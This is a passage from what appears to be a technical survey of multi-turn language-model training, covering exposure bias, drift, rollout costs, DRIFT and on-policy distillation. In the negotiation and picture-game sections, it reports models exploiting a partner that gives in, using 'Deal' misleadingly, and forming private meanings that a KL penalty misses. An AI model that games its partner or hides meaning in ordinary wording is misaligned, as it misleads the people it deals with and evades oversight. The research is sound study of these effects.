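| GRPO, anchored to the one-message version | 79.4% | 57.6% |
| MAIGO | 78.6% | 66.1% |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved by a similar amount, from 50.7% to 66.1%. More than half of the Qwen model's gain came from tool calls, where accuracy rose from 17.8% to 46.8%. Without the loss on middle replies, the average was still 61.6%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the rest of the method, mainly training on final answers.

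MAIGO shows that training can reduce this form of drift. It doesn't show that self-generated histories were essential, because no test replaced them with recorded ones while keeping the same targets. GRPO with a reward for correct answers gained only 2.4 points in the same 100 training steps, so a precise target for each word may have mattered more than the self-generated histories.

The method also trains the model to reply as if its earlier messages were absent, rather than to correct them. Suppose the tutor has written 3x − 4 = 18 and the student answers 3x = 22. The copy's input includes the original problem and the student's equation, but not the tutor's mistake. The copy can tell the student that the equation is wrong, but nothing in its input would lead it to acknowledge the error as its own.

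### How often one wrong turn follows another

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*EmoTrace*, 2026) measured repeated errors more directly, in emotional-support conversations. Before each reply, their models name the other person's emotion and a strategy, which can be checked against an expected answer. One model learned by supervised fine-tuning on recorded dialogues. The other, EmoTrace, also learned to prefer labels with better long-term results, and then to write better replies to go with them. The researchers tested the models over eight turns and counted how often one error followed another.

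| | Supervised on recorded dialogues | EmoTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy after a wrong strategy | 68% | 54% |
| Wrong emotion after a wrong emotion | 42% | 31% |
| Turns to recover from a strategy error | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Turns to recover from an emotion error | 2.3 | 1.4 |

In the earlier two-state example, the 68% and 54% would correspond to repair chances of 32% and 46% per turn. But errors can cluster even if none of them causes the next. The supervised model chose the wrong strategy 38% of the time on the ordinary test set. Suppose half the conversations were hard, with an error rate of 70%, and the other half easy, with an error rate of 6%. The overall error rate would still be 38%, and even with no carry-over between turns, an error would be followed by another 65% of the time, just under the observed 68%.

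A strategy also counts as "wrong" whenever it differs from the label, even though a good supporter might reasonably choose a strategy other than the labeled one. EmoTrace's advantage cannot be attributed to training on its own histories, because the training objective for its labels also takes its contexts from the dataset.

### What a decline over turns leaves open

Developers rarely disclose who wrote the earlier turns in their training conversations. Some of the 15 models that Laban and colleagues tested may have been trained on conversations they generated themselves, so the 39% drop in performance can't be attributed to recorded histories.

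Other explanations fit at least as well. If most training examples contain one complete request, a model learns to assume it has the information it needs and answer immediately. Scoring each reply alone produces the same habit because it undervalues clarifying questions. Either would hurt performance as soon as a user spread a task over two messages, which is when the loss appeared. Both could also happen with self-generated histories.

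To identify the cause of drift, researchers must either train the same model in different ways, as in REFUEL's comparison of win rates by turn, or change only the history given to one trained model. Kumar and colleagues used the second method to test self-correction and found that training on recorded attempts made a model worse at correcting its own. This result comes closer to demonstrating exposure bias than any decline in a finished chatbot's performance.

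### When practice changes the language

Drift became a practical problem when researchers let dialogue models practise on each other. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner, with each item worth different points to each side. The networks first imitated 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for the points they won.

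Lewis and colleagues report that when both partners kept learning, their messages diverged from human language, but give no measurement of the divergence. To counter it, they froze one partner as a copy of the imitation model and followed every four reinforcement-learning updates with one supervised update on human dialogues.

Some drift remained, as perplexity on people's messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86 (lower perplexity means the model finds the text more predictable). Lewis and colleagues point out that the increase may partly reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

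| Training | Points against the frozen partner | Points against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |

After practice, the model negotiated better against its training partner but won fewer points from people when failed negotiations counted as zero. Models trained or run to maximise points tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The frozen partner eventually gave in, but people often chose to walk away with nothing. Freezing the partner had limited the drift in language, but the model could still exploit the partner's tendency to give in.

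A version that also planned by simulating the rest of the negotiation sometimes began a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human data, such openings usually came at the end of a negotiation, so the model may have used them to get an offer accepted. It was using an ordinary English word in a way that no longer matched what a person would take it to mean.

### Three kinds of language drift

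Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, separated changes of this sort with a simpler game. A speaker describes one of two pictures in a single message, and a listener has to pick the right picture. They distinguish three kinds of drift:

- **Structural drift:** the message stops being fluent. They measured this by how probable a language model found it.
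- **Semantic drift:** the words no longer fit the picture, as when a speaker says "tree" for the ground. For this they used a model that also saw the picture.
- **Pragmatic drift:** the listener understands something that a person wouldn't. The sign is a higher success rate with the trained listener than with people.

The speaker started as a model that wrote captions. In the table, fluency is the logarithm of the message's probability, so lower numbers are worse. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

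| Speaker | Fluency | Success with the listener it trained with | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | −8.6 | 77% | 78% |
| Rewarded for success, no penalty | −442.0 | 82% | 62% |
| Rewarded, with a KL penalty | −11.8 | 79% | 69% |
| Rewarded while still learning human captions | −10.7 | 90% | 69% |
| Caption model frozen, learns only which caption to pick | −10.0 | 83% | 86% |

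Without a KL penalty, the speaker produced messages such as "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times. Adding the penalty brought most of the fluency back, as did continued practice on human captions, but people still understood both speakers less well than the original caption model.

A KL penalty protects fluency more easily than meaning. Under the formula for the best policy, training can multiply the odds of one message against another by $e^{(r-r')/\beta}$, where $r$ and $r'$ are their rewards. In this game the rewards were 1 and −1, so with a made-up $\beta$ of 0.1 the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. The model that saw the pictures rated the repetitive messages around $e^{270}$ times less likely than ordinary captions, so the penalty rules them out. Using an ordinary caption with a private meaning adds almost no penalty, because the caption was likely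 to begin with.

Lazaridou and colleagues demonstrated this with a speaker model that could only choose among captions written by people, so every message was fluent and true. When only the part that chose a caption was trained, people identified the right picture 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When the parts of both models that processed the pictures were also trained, the listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose a caption stating that Mike had a hat, which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one. The caption had evidently acquired some extra meaning between the two models.

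Two tutoring models could do the same. If the tutor and the simulated student both learned from a reward for correct answers, "let's tidy this up" might come to mean "the answer is 10". A penalty on unusual wording wouldn't detect this. Keeping the student fixed makes such a code harder to develop. In the picture game, using a fixed listener raised people's success with the KL-penalised speaker from 69% to 75%. The simulators in REFUEL and in Wang and colleagues' experiment also stayed fixed while the assistant learned.

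### Collapse into templates

A model can become repetitive even when it is the only one being trained. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters on simple games and one with 3 billion parameters on an online-shopping task. The models wrote their reasoning before each action. Performance on several of the games improved at first and then collapsed, but it kept improving on the shopping task, where the model started out doing well.

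In a game where models chose between two options with uncertain rewards, they gave varied reasons for their choices early in training but later produced nearly the same text each time. Wang and colleagues call this an *Echo Trap*, in which training keeps reinforcing a phrase that happened to accompany success until the alternatives disappear. The game has only one turn, so the repetition must have come from training rather than from the models copying their earlier replies in the conversation.

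Some measurements changed before the average reward did. In PPO training on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards between attempts at the same task dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Runs usually did not recover after very large parameter updates.

The main remedy was to train only on the starting positions from which the model's results varied most, because it learns little from attempts that all end the same way. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the most varied 75% extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less. These are tiny models on artificial tasks, so the step counts won't carry over to a large chatbot, but the spread of rewards is easy to monitor in any run. The subtitle of *RAGEN-2* (2026), "Reasoning Collapse in Agentic RL", indicates that the problem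 was still open a year later.

### What each kind of training tends to produce

None of these studies of training drift compared self-generated histories with recorded ones, and the picture game has no history. All of them rewarded the model for success, and most used a partner that responds differently from a person. Rewards can also cause drift with recorded histories, as they did in Gao and colleagues' scripted experiment and in the experiment with a simulated patient.

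Self-generated histories could still make drift worse, because a phrase that training has reinforced then also appears in the earlier turns the model continues from. In recorded histories, those turns don't change.

| Training | What it tends to produce | Mechanism | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating replies to recorded histories | Conversation drift: poor recovery from the model's own mistakes | The model never practises on histories containing those mistakes | Moderate. One good test over two attempts, but declines in finished chatbots have other explanations |
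| Rewarding final replies to recorded histories | Strong openings and weaker later turns, plus habits that please the reward model | Early replies get no credit for later results, and the reward has flaws | Moderate for weaker later turns, though conversation lengths differed. Limited for the habits |
| Rewarding whole conversations with a fixed partner | Training drift: tactics that work mainly on that partner, and sometimes repeated templates | Training reinforces whatever succeeded, and attempts become more alike | Good for partner-specific tactics, including a test with people. Limited for templates, which appeared in small models on games |
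| Rewarding conversations while both partners learn | Broken language or private meanings | The partners adapt to each other, and success doesn't depend on human usage | Strong in small, older models. Untested here in current chatbots |

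## The cost of full rollouts, and methods that reuse or mix conversations

Last-turn training generates only final replies, while a full rollout generates everything after the opening message. Each message in a rollout depends on the one before it, so the model and the simulated user can't generate their messages in parallel.

### Counting replies

For example, a training run might use conversations with five assistant turns, an opening message from a dataset and eight samples per prompt. In last-turn training on a recorded history, the model writes eight final replies per prompt, and it can write them all at once because none depends on another. With full rollouts, each of the eight conversations contains five replies and four simulated user messages, for a total of 40 replies and 32 user messages. The conversations can run in parallel, but the nine messages within each have to come one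 after another, so generation takes nine stages instead of one.

A REFUEL pair that branches at turn $h$ needs $h-1$ replies for the roll-in, two candidate replies, and $5-h$ more for each of the two endings:

$$(h-1)+2+2(5-h)=11-h$$

It also needs $9-h$ user messages. If every turn is equally likely, the average is 8 replies and 6 user messages, compared with 2 replies for a last-turn pair. (Gao and colleagues also chose the length at random from one to five turns, which lowers the averages to 5 and 3.)

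| Training, five-turn conversations | Replies generated | Simulated user messages | Successive stages | Replies trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded history, eight final replies | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| One self-generated history, eight final replies | 12 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Eight full rollouts | 40 | 32 | 9 | 40 |
| Recorded history, pair of final replies | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Recorded history, pair at a random turn, both finished | 6 | 4 | 5 on average | 2 |
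| REFUEL pair | 8 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

For pairs, finishing both conversations to see how each reply turns out takes more generation than producing the history. It adds four replies and four user messages, while a self-generated roll-in adds only two of each. Eight full rollouts also provide more training data than eight final replies, because training can use all 40 replies in the rollouts.

The simulator's size can affect the computation needed as much as the number of messages does. In REFUEL's main experiment, the assistant had 8 billion parameters and the simulated user had 70 billion. If a reply has 300 tokens, a user message has 50, and computation per token is proportional to model size, the six user messages take slightly more computation than the eight replies. Generating a REFUEL pair then takes about eight times as much computation as generating a last-turn pair, compared with four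 times if only the replies are counted.

Successive stages also waste time. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, note that a synchronous system has to wait for the slowest reply in each batch while other hardware stands idle. If a reply usually takes 10 seconds but one in 20 takes a minute, a stage with eight replies lasts 27 seconds on average. Five such stages, each starting only when the previous one has finished, take over two minutes on average, not counting the time the simulated user takes to write.

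### Costs that the counts leave out

It takes many full rollouts to tell good early replies from bad ones. Suppose lessons succeed 90% of the time when the tutor opens with a question and 70% of the time when it opens with an explanation. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error after about 30 lessons with each opening. A reward model can score the openings immediately, but it may give the worse one a higher score.

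Judging whole conversations is also more work. Two five-turn conversations with the same opening contain 19 different messages, while two final replies and their shared history contain 11. The developer also needs a user simulator. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, describe these simulators as difficult to build and validate, and say that many specialised tasks have none.

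Recorded conversations also have drawbacks. Someone has to collect them, and people tell chatbots about their health, work and families, so the developer needs a lawful basis for using the logs and a way to remove personal details. Removing these details can damage the conversation, for example when a later reply depends on one of them.

Recordings also become outdated, because they preserve the habits of the assistant that took part, and each new version of the model may resemble that assistant less. A developer can generate simulated conversations with a new model immediately, but has to wait for people to use that model before collecting new recordings.

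### Mixing generated text into recorded conversations

Scheduled sampling was an early attempt to get some of the benefit of self-generated text while still training on recorded text. It gradually replaces recorded words in the input with the model's own predictions.

Xu and colleagues adapted it to dialogue with the following schedule, where $\alpha$ is the probability of considering replacements at all and $n$ is the number of passes through the data so far:

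$$\alpha=1-\frac{k}{k+e^{(n-w)/k}}$$

With $k=5$ and $w=32$, the probability is 0.03% at the start, 17% after 32 passes, 50% after 40 and 88% after 50. A generated word then replaces a recorded one only if the model's representation of its meaning is close enough to that of a word in the reference. The required similarity rises from 0.9 towards 1. This keeps nonsense out of the input, but probably also most of the mistakes the model would need to practise on.

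In UBARv2, Yang and colleagues moved the idea from words to whole conversations. Each assistant turn in their booking dialogues includes notes on what the user wants, a database result, an action and a reply. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train on recorded dialogues for 60 to 75 passes.
2. Go through each dialogue turn by turn and have the model write its own notes, given the conversation so far and any notes already replaced.
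3. At each turn, use the generated notes instead of the recorded ones with a fixed probability.
4. Train on these mixed dialogues for five more passes.

They tried several rules for what to replace, including the action and reply, but settled on replacing only the notes. A replacement probability of 1% worked best. At that rate, a five-turn dialogue has a 5% chance of containing any generated notes in one pass, and a 22% chance over five passes.

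The model also learns to write the generated notes, since they become part of the training target. This avoids the "I took a walk" problem, but it can teach the model to repeat its own errors. That may be one reason such a low rate worked best.

Mixing in generated notes brought the small gain mentioned earlier, from 93.8 to 95.0 on the combined score. R-Drop, which uses no generated text, raised the score from 93.8 to 100.3. It processes the same dialogue twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and penalises differences between the two predictions.

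The final system combined generated notes with a variant of R-Drop that also hides parts of the input, and it scored 101.6. R-Drop alone scored 100.3. Yang and colleagues tested four ways of hiding text, and three of them scored within 0.3 points of R-Drop alone. So there is little evidence that the generated notes helped much once R-Drop was in use.

One of the paper's test dialogues shows why replacing whole replies is harder. The recorded assistant recommends a hotel and gives its address, but both the old system and UBARv2 instead ask how many stars the user wants. A live user would probably have answered that question, but the recorded user says, "you just gave me the address. does it have free parking?" The old system answers yes without having named a hotel. UBARv2 supplies the name but still leaves out the address.

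### Generating the conversations once

A developer can avoid such mismatches by storing whole conversations that the model generated itself. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics problems with up to five attempts. After each wrong answer, the model receives the message "Incorrect. Please think again." The conversation stops at the first correct answer. A program checks the answers and the feedback never changes, so the method needs no simulated user.

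DRIFT generates 16 conversations per problem with a frozen copy of the starting model, scores them, and then trains on the stored text. Good conversations get more weight. The weights come from the familiar aim of earning a high reward without moving too far from the starting model, applied here to a whole conversation $\tau$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}[R(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

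Here $p_\pi(\tau)$ and $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ are the probabilities of the conversation under the model in training and the frozen copy. As with single replies, the best distribution has a closed form:

$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

If samples from $p^*$ were available, the model could simply learn to imitate them. Only samples from the frozen copy are available, but multiplying each one by $p^*(\tau)/p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ corrects for the difference:

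$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p^*}[-\log p_\pi(\tau)]=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}\big(-\log p_\pi(\tau)\big)\right]$$

The fraction is the conversation's weight. DRIFT estimates $Z$ by averaging $e^{R/\beta}$ over the 16 conversations for the same problem, so it needs no new conversations during training.

Imitating $p^*$ differs from solving the original problem in the direction of the KL divergence. Online reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\|p^*)$, while weighted imitation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_\pi)$. If the model can represent $p^*$, both have their minimum there. Otherwise, the two methods may produce different approximations of $p^*$.

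### Why DRIFT does not imitate rejected attempts

For a conversation with $L$ attempts and $E$ different answers, the score is

$$R=0.9^{L-1}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{solved}]-0.5\left(1-\frac{E}{L}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\text{solved}]$ is 1 for a solved problem and 0 otherwise. The formula rewards early success and penalises repeated answers. The table shows the weights for four invented conversations about one problem, with $\beta=0.1$ as in the experiments and no repeated answers.

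| Conversation | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first attempt | 1.00 | 2.64 |
| Right on the second | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Right on the third | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Wrong five times | 0.00 | 0.0001 |

The exact formula applies a conversation's weight to every reply in it. In the third conversation, the model would imitate each of the two wrong answers as strongly as the right one. With enough samples this still improves the model, because right first answers make up only a quarter of the first answers here but get two thirds of the total weight. But part of the training goes into making rejected answers more likely.

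DRIFT trains the model only on the last reply and keeps the earlier attempts in the history. In a comparison on 500 maths problems, this gave higher accuracy and steadier training than applying the weights to every reply. However, leaving out the earlier replies departs from the exact objective, and the possible error grows with the number left out.

This rule doesn't exclude every wrong answer. The weights for one problem always average 1, so if all 16 conversations fail, the model is still trained to imitate their last wrong answers at the usual weight. Mu and colleagues report that 5.8% of problems had no successful conversation.

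### Results and running time

The main online comparison is UFO, which uses the same kind of fixed feedback but generates new conversations throughout training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over three maths tests and three tests of general knowledge and science.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 48.1 | 64.8 |
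| Fine-tuning on DRIFT's conversations, equal weights | 54.9 | 50.0 | 65.6 |
| UFO, online | 60.2 | 56.1 | 67.9 |
| DRIFT | 60.5 | 55.6 | 68.3 |

DRIFT and UFO are effectively tied. For the smaller Qwen model, the limited number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.7 points. The gap between DRIFT and plain fine-tuning is larger, but it may not come entirely from DRIFT's exponential weights. Plain fine-tuning gives every conversation the same weight, including the roughly one in four that ended without a right answer. A version that discarded these failures and weighted the successes equally would have shown whether the exponential weights improve on simply removing failures.

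The tests also favour models that keep changing their answer. GPQA, one of the science tests, has four options per question, so a model that never repeats a rejected option must be right by the fourth attempt. On the smaller Qwen model, DRIFT's lead over plain fine-tuning is 2.8 points in maths and 8.3 in the other tests, which include GPQA. Mu and colleagues give an example of UFO's model cycling through the options with the same reasoning each time, and acknowledge that their own model also guesses when it lacks knowledge.

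As the maximum number of turns increased, DRIFT and plain fine-tuning took only slightly longer, while UFO became much slower. The measurements cover GPU time for 200 training steps on two sets of four GPUs, including the time DRIFT spends generating its conversations.

Much of this advantage may come from when the conversations are generated rather than how many there are. Suppose both methods use batches of 128 conversations and DRIFT uses each conversation once. Both then need 25,600 conversations for 200 steps. With enough hardware, DRIFT could generate all of them in five successive rounds of attempts. The online method has to wait for each update before generating the next batch, so it needs up to five rounds at every step, or up to 1,000 in total. DRIFT can also reuse its stored conversations when a developer repeats training with different settings.

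### What a single collection cannot provide

DRIFT can only strengthen behaviour that the frozen model has already shown. If that model uses a particular approach in 1 of 100 conversations, 16 samples per problem will include it for only 15% of problems. A model trained online could learn the approach from those problems and start using it on others. Once it used the approach in 1 of 10 conversations, 16 new samples per problem would include it for 81% of problems.

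To test whether newer conversations help, Mu and colleagues stopped training after 100 of the 200 steps, had the partly trained model generate a new set, and trained on that for the remaining steps. The average for the smaller Qwen model rose, as expected, but only from 60.5 to 61.2, which is too small a gain to be convincing with these tests. Using DRIFT for the first 100 steps and UFO for the next 100 produced a larger gain, scoring 2.3 points more than UFO alone. Starting with plain fine-tuning instead of DRIFT brought no such benefit.

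Mu and colleagues limit their claims to short conversations with fixed feedback and a reliable check of each answer, and ordinary dialogue lacks all three. Training only the final reply would ignore a tutor's early question, for example, even though that question isn't a failed attempt. Restoring the weights for every reply would create a different problem, because a real user's response is partly random.

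Suppose one early reply from the tutor always leads to a final score of 0.7, while a riskier one leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the user. The safe reply has the better average score. But with $\beta=0.1$, conversations containing the risky reply get about ten times as much weight on average, because $e^{10}$ is so much larger than $e^7$. Training would therefore favor the risky reply, even though its high scores depend on which user the tutor happens to get.

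### Using each deployed model's conversations

Jiang and colleagues propose a repeated cycle in which a company deploys a model, records its conversations with users for days or weeks, retrains it, and deploys the new version. Their method, IterPO, first trains a value model on the logs to predict the sum of the rewards that followed each reply, with later rewards counting for less. The language model then writes new replies to the logged histories, and ordinary GRPO trains it on the value model's scores for those replies.

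By the earlier counts, sampling eight replies per history requires the same amount of generation as last-turn training, with no simulated user messages. The value model can still score a clarifying question by what it led to. The logged histories are self-generated at the start of each round, and they become more outdated only until the next deployment.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new model's replies have at least as much long-run value as the old model's after *every* history, the new model performs at least as well as the old one over whole conversations. The logs contain only some of those histories, and the value model can be wrong about replies that the deployed model rarely gave. Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the deployed model to vary its style, for example in tone and length, so that the logs cover more replies. But the resulting conversations no longer come from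 the policy whose value the method needs to estimate, so the calculation requires a further correction.

In six negotiation tasks, the paper reports better results over several rounds than single-turn and multi-turn baselines. A fixed language model played the other side, so the experiments don't test the method with the real users it is meant for.

### How old a stored conversation can be

A self-generated conversation becomes off-policy as training changes the model. In principle, weighting can correct the mismatch. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the history and $\pi$ is the current model, the exact weight is

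$$\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s_h)}{d_h^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_h)}=\prod_{j=1}^{h-1}\frac{\pi(y_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j\mid s_j)}$$

The probabilities of the user's messages cancel, because the same user answers both models. In practice, the weight quickly becomes extreme, because it is a product of probability ratios over every token in the model's earlier replies. If there are four earlier replies of 200 tokens each, and each token has become 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.0003. The ratios in standard GRPO don't solve this, because they adjust for the change in probability of the token being trained, not of the history before it.

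Stored histories go stale faster at later turns. Suppose each update changes the probabilities of replies by at most 0.002, on the scale from 0 to 2 used in the bounds above. After 50 updates, a stored history could differ from a current one by up to 0.1 at the second turn and 0.4 at the fifth. The same batch may therefore be recent enough for training second replies but too old for training fifth replies.

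Counting updates is also misleading without the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. Song and colleagues trained small Llama models with GRPO on single replies and varied the number of updates, $S$, between refreshes of the model that generates text. The largest stable learning rate $\eta$ was roughly proportional to $1/S$. In unstable runs, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before collapse, so a run could improve for a long time and still be unstable.

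Reusing data can slow learning well before it causes a collapse. In *RAGEN*'s game experiments, Wang and colleagues found that generating new rollouts for every update led to faster learning and better results on other tasks than reusing one set for five or ten updates.

Many systems accept slightly old data so that generation and training can run at the same time. *DivOPD* (2026), a method for training multi-turn agents with a teacher, allows rollouts from up to two model versions ago. A strict age limit wastes some rollouts. If 64 remain usable for two updates and each update uses 20, at least 24 are never trained on. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the delay during generation from the time a finished rollout waits for training. Its method rejects some stale rollouts, which improved results in single-turn and multi-turn maths while keeping most of the speed gained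 by running generation and training together.

Other methods work with much older conversations. REFUEL refreshed its data only once, between its two rounds, and DRIFT normally never does. Even a large difference between the model that generated the data and the one learning from it need not be harmful. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), a model learned to solve mazes offline from the saved attempts of an earlier online run. Training on attempts from the last ten of the run's 1,000 steps gave a success rate of 0.247, compared with 0.252 for the online run. Using only the last step's attempts gave 0.157, so the newest data wasn't enough by itself. The method still required a full online run first, and the mazes involved no conversation.

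Differences in training data and testing may explain why DRIFT succeeded while Kumar and colleagues found that training on the starting model's attempts made a model worse at correcting its own attempts. Their fine-tuning data paired wrong and right solutions that the model had written separately. In DRIFT's data, the model wrote each correction with its own mistake already in the conversation. DRIFT's test is also easier in one respect, because the conversation ends once the model answers correctly, so the model can't replace a right answer with a wrong one.

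There is therefore no fixed number of updates after which a self-generated history starts to act like a recorded one. Developers could look for that point during training with the kind of test Kumar and colleagues used. The developers would give the current model both stored histories and new ones from the same opening messages, then score its next replies. If the model keeps improving on the stored histories but not on the new ones, the stored histories are too old.

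## Learning from a teacher model on self-generated histories

DAgger needs an expert who can write a fresh reply to any history the model gets itself into. *On-policy distillation* gives that job to a stronger model, the teacher. The model being trained, called the student, produces the whole conversation, and the teacher then supplies its own probabilities for each word of the student's replies. (Since "student" now means a model, the person learning algebra in the tutoring example is "the pupil" in this section.)

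### A correction for every word

One training step has three parts:

1. The student holds a conversation with a user, or works through a task with tools.
2. The teacher reads the same text. At each position in the student's replies, it gives a probability for every word that could come next.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at all of these positions.

With $y_{h,<i}$ for the part of reply $h$ before word $i$, the usual loss is

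$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{student's conversations}}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_h,y_{h,<i})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teach}}(\cdot\mid s_h,y_{h,<i})\big)\right]$$

This order, with the student first, is called *reverse* KL. It mainly penalises the student for producing words to which the teacher gives low probability. *Forward* KL puts the teacher first and penalises the student for giving low probability to words that the teacher is likely to produce.

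Suppose the tutor has written 3x − 4 = 18 and the pupil has answered 3x = 22. The student model would start its next reply with "Great" 90% of the time and "Wait" 10% of the time, while the teacher model would start with "Great" 20% of the time and "Wait" 80% of the time. The reverse KL is 1.15, and training makes "Wait" more likely.

There were good reasons to expect this to fix exposure bias, because the student model trains on histories that contain its own mistakes and learns what a better model would do next. The feedback is also much more detailed than a reward. GRPO gives every token of a failed lesson the same advantage, whereas a teacher model can score the opening question well and the arithmetic two turns later poorly.

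But the method inherits DAgger's assumption that the expert gives good advice wherever the learner ends up. A person playing a kart-racing game can usually steer back onto the road from a position they would never have driven into. A teacher model may be less reliable, because a weaker model's muddled history may lie well outside the teacher's own training distribution. The teacher could then have the same mismatch that its corrections are supposed to remove from the student.

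### Histories that the teacher would not have produced

Several papers from 2026 report signs that this happens. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher. The tasks were household chores in the text game ALFWorld, school science experiments in ScienceWorld, and shopping in WebShop, a simulated online store. Here a turn is one action by the model, followed by a response from the game or store.

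They measured the teacher's perplexity on the student's words, which is high when the teacher assigns those words low probability. Perplexity rose with each turn, and its overall level fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200. They conclude that the teacher is least reliable where the student most needs help.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCOD*, had found a similar rise in the divergence between student and teacher on ALFWorld. With their two smallest Qwen3 students, the divergence also grew over training steps, and the success rate fell to almost zero.

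Neither measurement shows directly that the teacher was wrong, because a teacher that would have avoided the student's mistake should also assign low probability to the student's words. A stronger test would let the teacher take over at, say, the student's tenth turn and count how often it completes the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rising divergence could mean either that the student imitates poorly or that the teacher has become uncertain.

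Runs also end when the task is complete, so late turns come disproportionately from runs that are going badly. Average perplexity could therefore rise from turn to turn even if it stayed flat within each run.

A third paper, *TurnOPD* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern, with reverse KL highest in the first turns and lower afterwards on both ALFWorld and a search task. Zhou and colleagues' ALFWorld teacher had been trained on the game with reinforcement learning, while Li and colleagues used a general-purpose model that completed only about 40% of the ALFWorld tasks itself. The prompts may matter too, since Zhou and colleagues gave the models the full history, while Li and colleagues included only the most recent steps (two in the final evaluation).

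### Why a small divergence can mislead

To test whether a falling divergence means that the student has learned what the teacher knows, Zhou and colleagues compared runs that eventually succeeded with runs that failed. On ALFWorld, the divergence was mostly lower in the failed runs, especially at later turns. In the search task, it was higher in the failed runs, as one would expect, but the difference shrank at later turns.

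Their explanation is that failing runs often turn into loops. Once the history contains the same useless action five times, both models predict a sixth. To formalise this, they suppose that the context forces a share $\lambda$ of each model's next-word probability onto the same distribution $F$, and that the models can disagree only in the remaining share:

$$\pi=\lambda F+(1-\lambda)\,\pi^{\text{free}},\qquad \pi_{\text{teach}}=\lambda F+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{teach}}^{\text{free}}$$

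KL divergence is convex, so mixing the same distribution into both sides can only shrink it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teach}})\;\le\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{free}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teach}}^{\text{free}})$$

If the context forces 90% of the probability, the disagreement of 1.15 between "Great" and "Wait" contributes at most 0.115 to the training signal, even if the two models' preferences differ as much as before.

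The inequality holds whenever the decomposition does, but nobody can measure $\lambda$ in a real model, so this remains a plausible explanation of the loops. It does show that divergence is a poor measure of the teacher's reliability, because a high value may reflect a useful correction and a low one may mean that the student's history has led the teacher to continue the same loop.

### Letting the teacher take some of the turns

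Li and colleagues' remedy, Guided-OPD, keeps early training close to histories the teacher would produce. The teacher writes each turn with probability $\beta$ and the student writes it otherwise, both continuing from the same history.

The probability starts at 1 and falls to zero over the first 80% of training. With their 250 training steps, it follows the curve

$$\beta_t=\frac{1+\cos(\pi t/200)}{2}\qquad\text{for } t\le 200$$

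and stays at zero for the last 50 steps. It is 0.85 at step 50, 0.5 at step 100 and 0.15 at step 150, where a run of 30 turns would still contain four or five by the teacher. In the final phase, every history is entirely self-generated, as it will be in use.

This resembles scheduled sampling, but with whole turns instead of words. It avoids the "I took a walk" problem because the teacher writes each of its turns in response to the history so far. Training uses reverse KL on the student's turns to correct what the student did. It uses forward KL on the teacher's turns, so the student has to assign probability to actions it wouldn't have chosen.

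Each cell in the table gives the average score on ScienceWorld and WebShop, including partial credit, followed by the average success rate across all tests. Li and colleagues reran TCOD, which is Wang and colleagues' method.

| Student | Plain on-policy distillation | TCOD | Guided-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 25.2 / 11.3% | 31.0 / 12.6% | 34.0 / 15.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 32.3 / 16.1% | 34.3 / 17.5% | 37.9 / 19.9% |
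| 4 billion | 38.7 / 21.1% | 39.5 / 23.1% | 42.6 / 25.4% |

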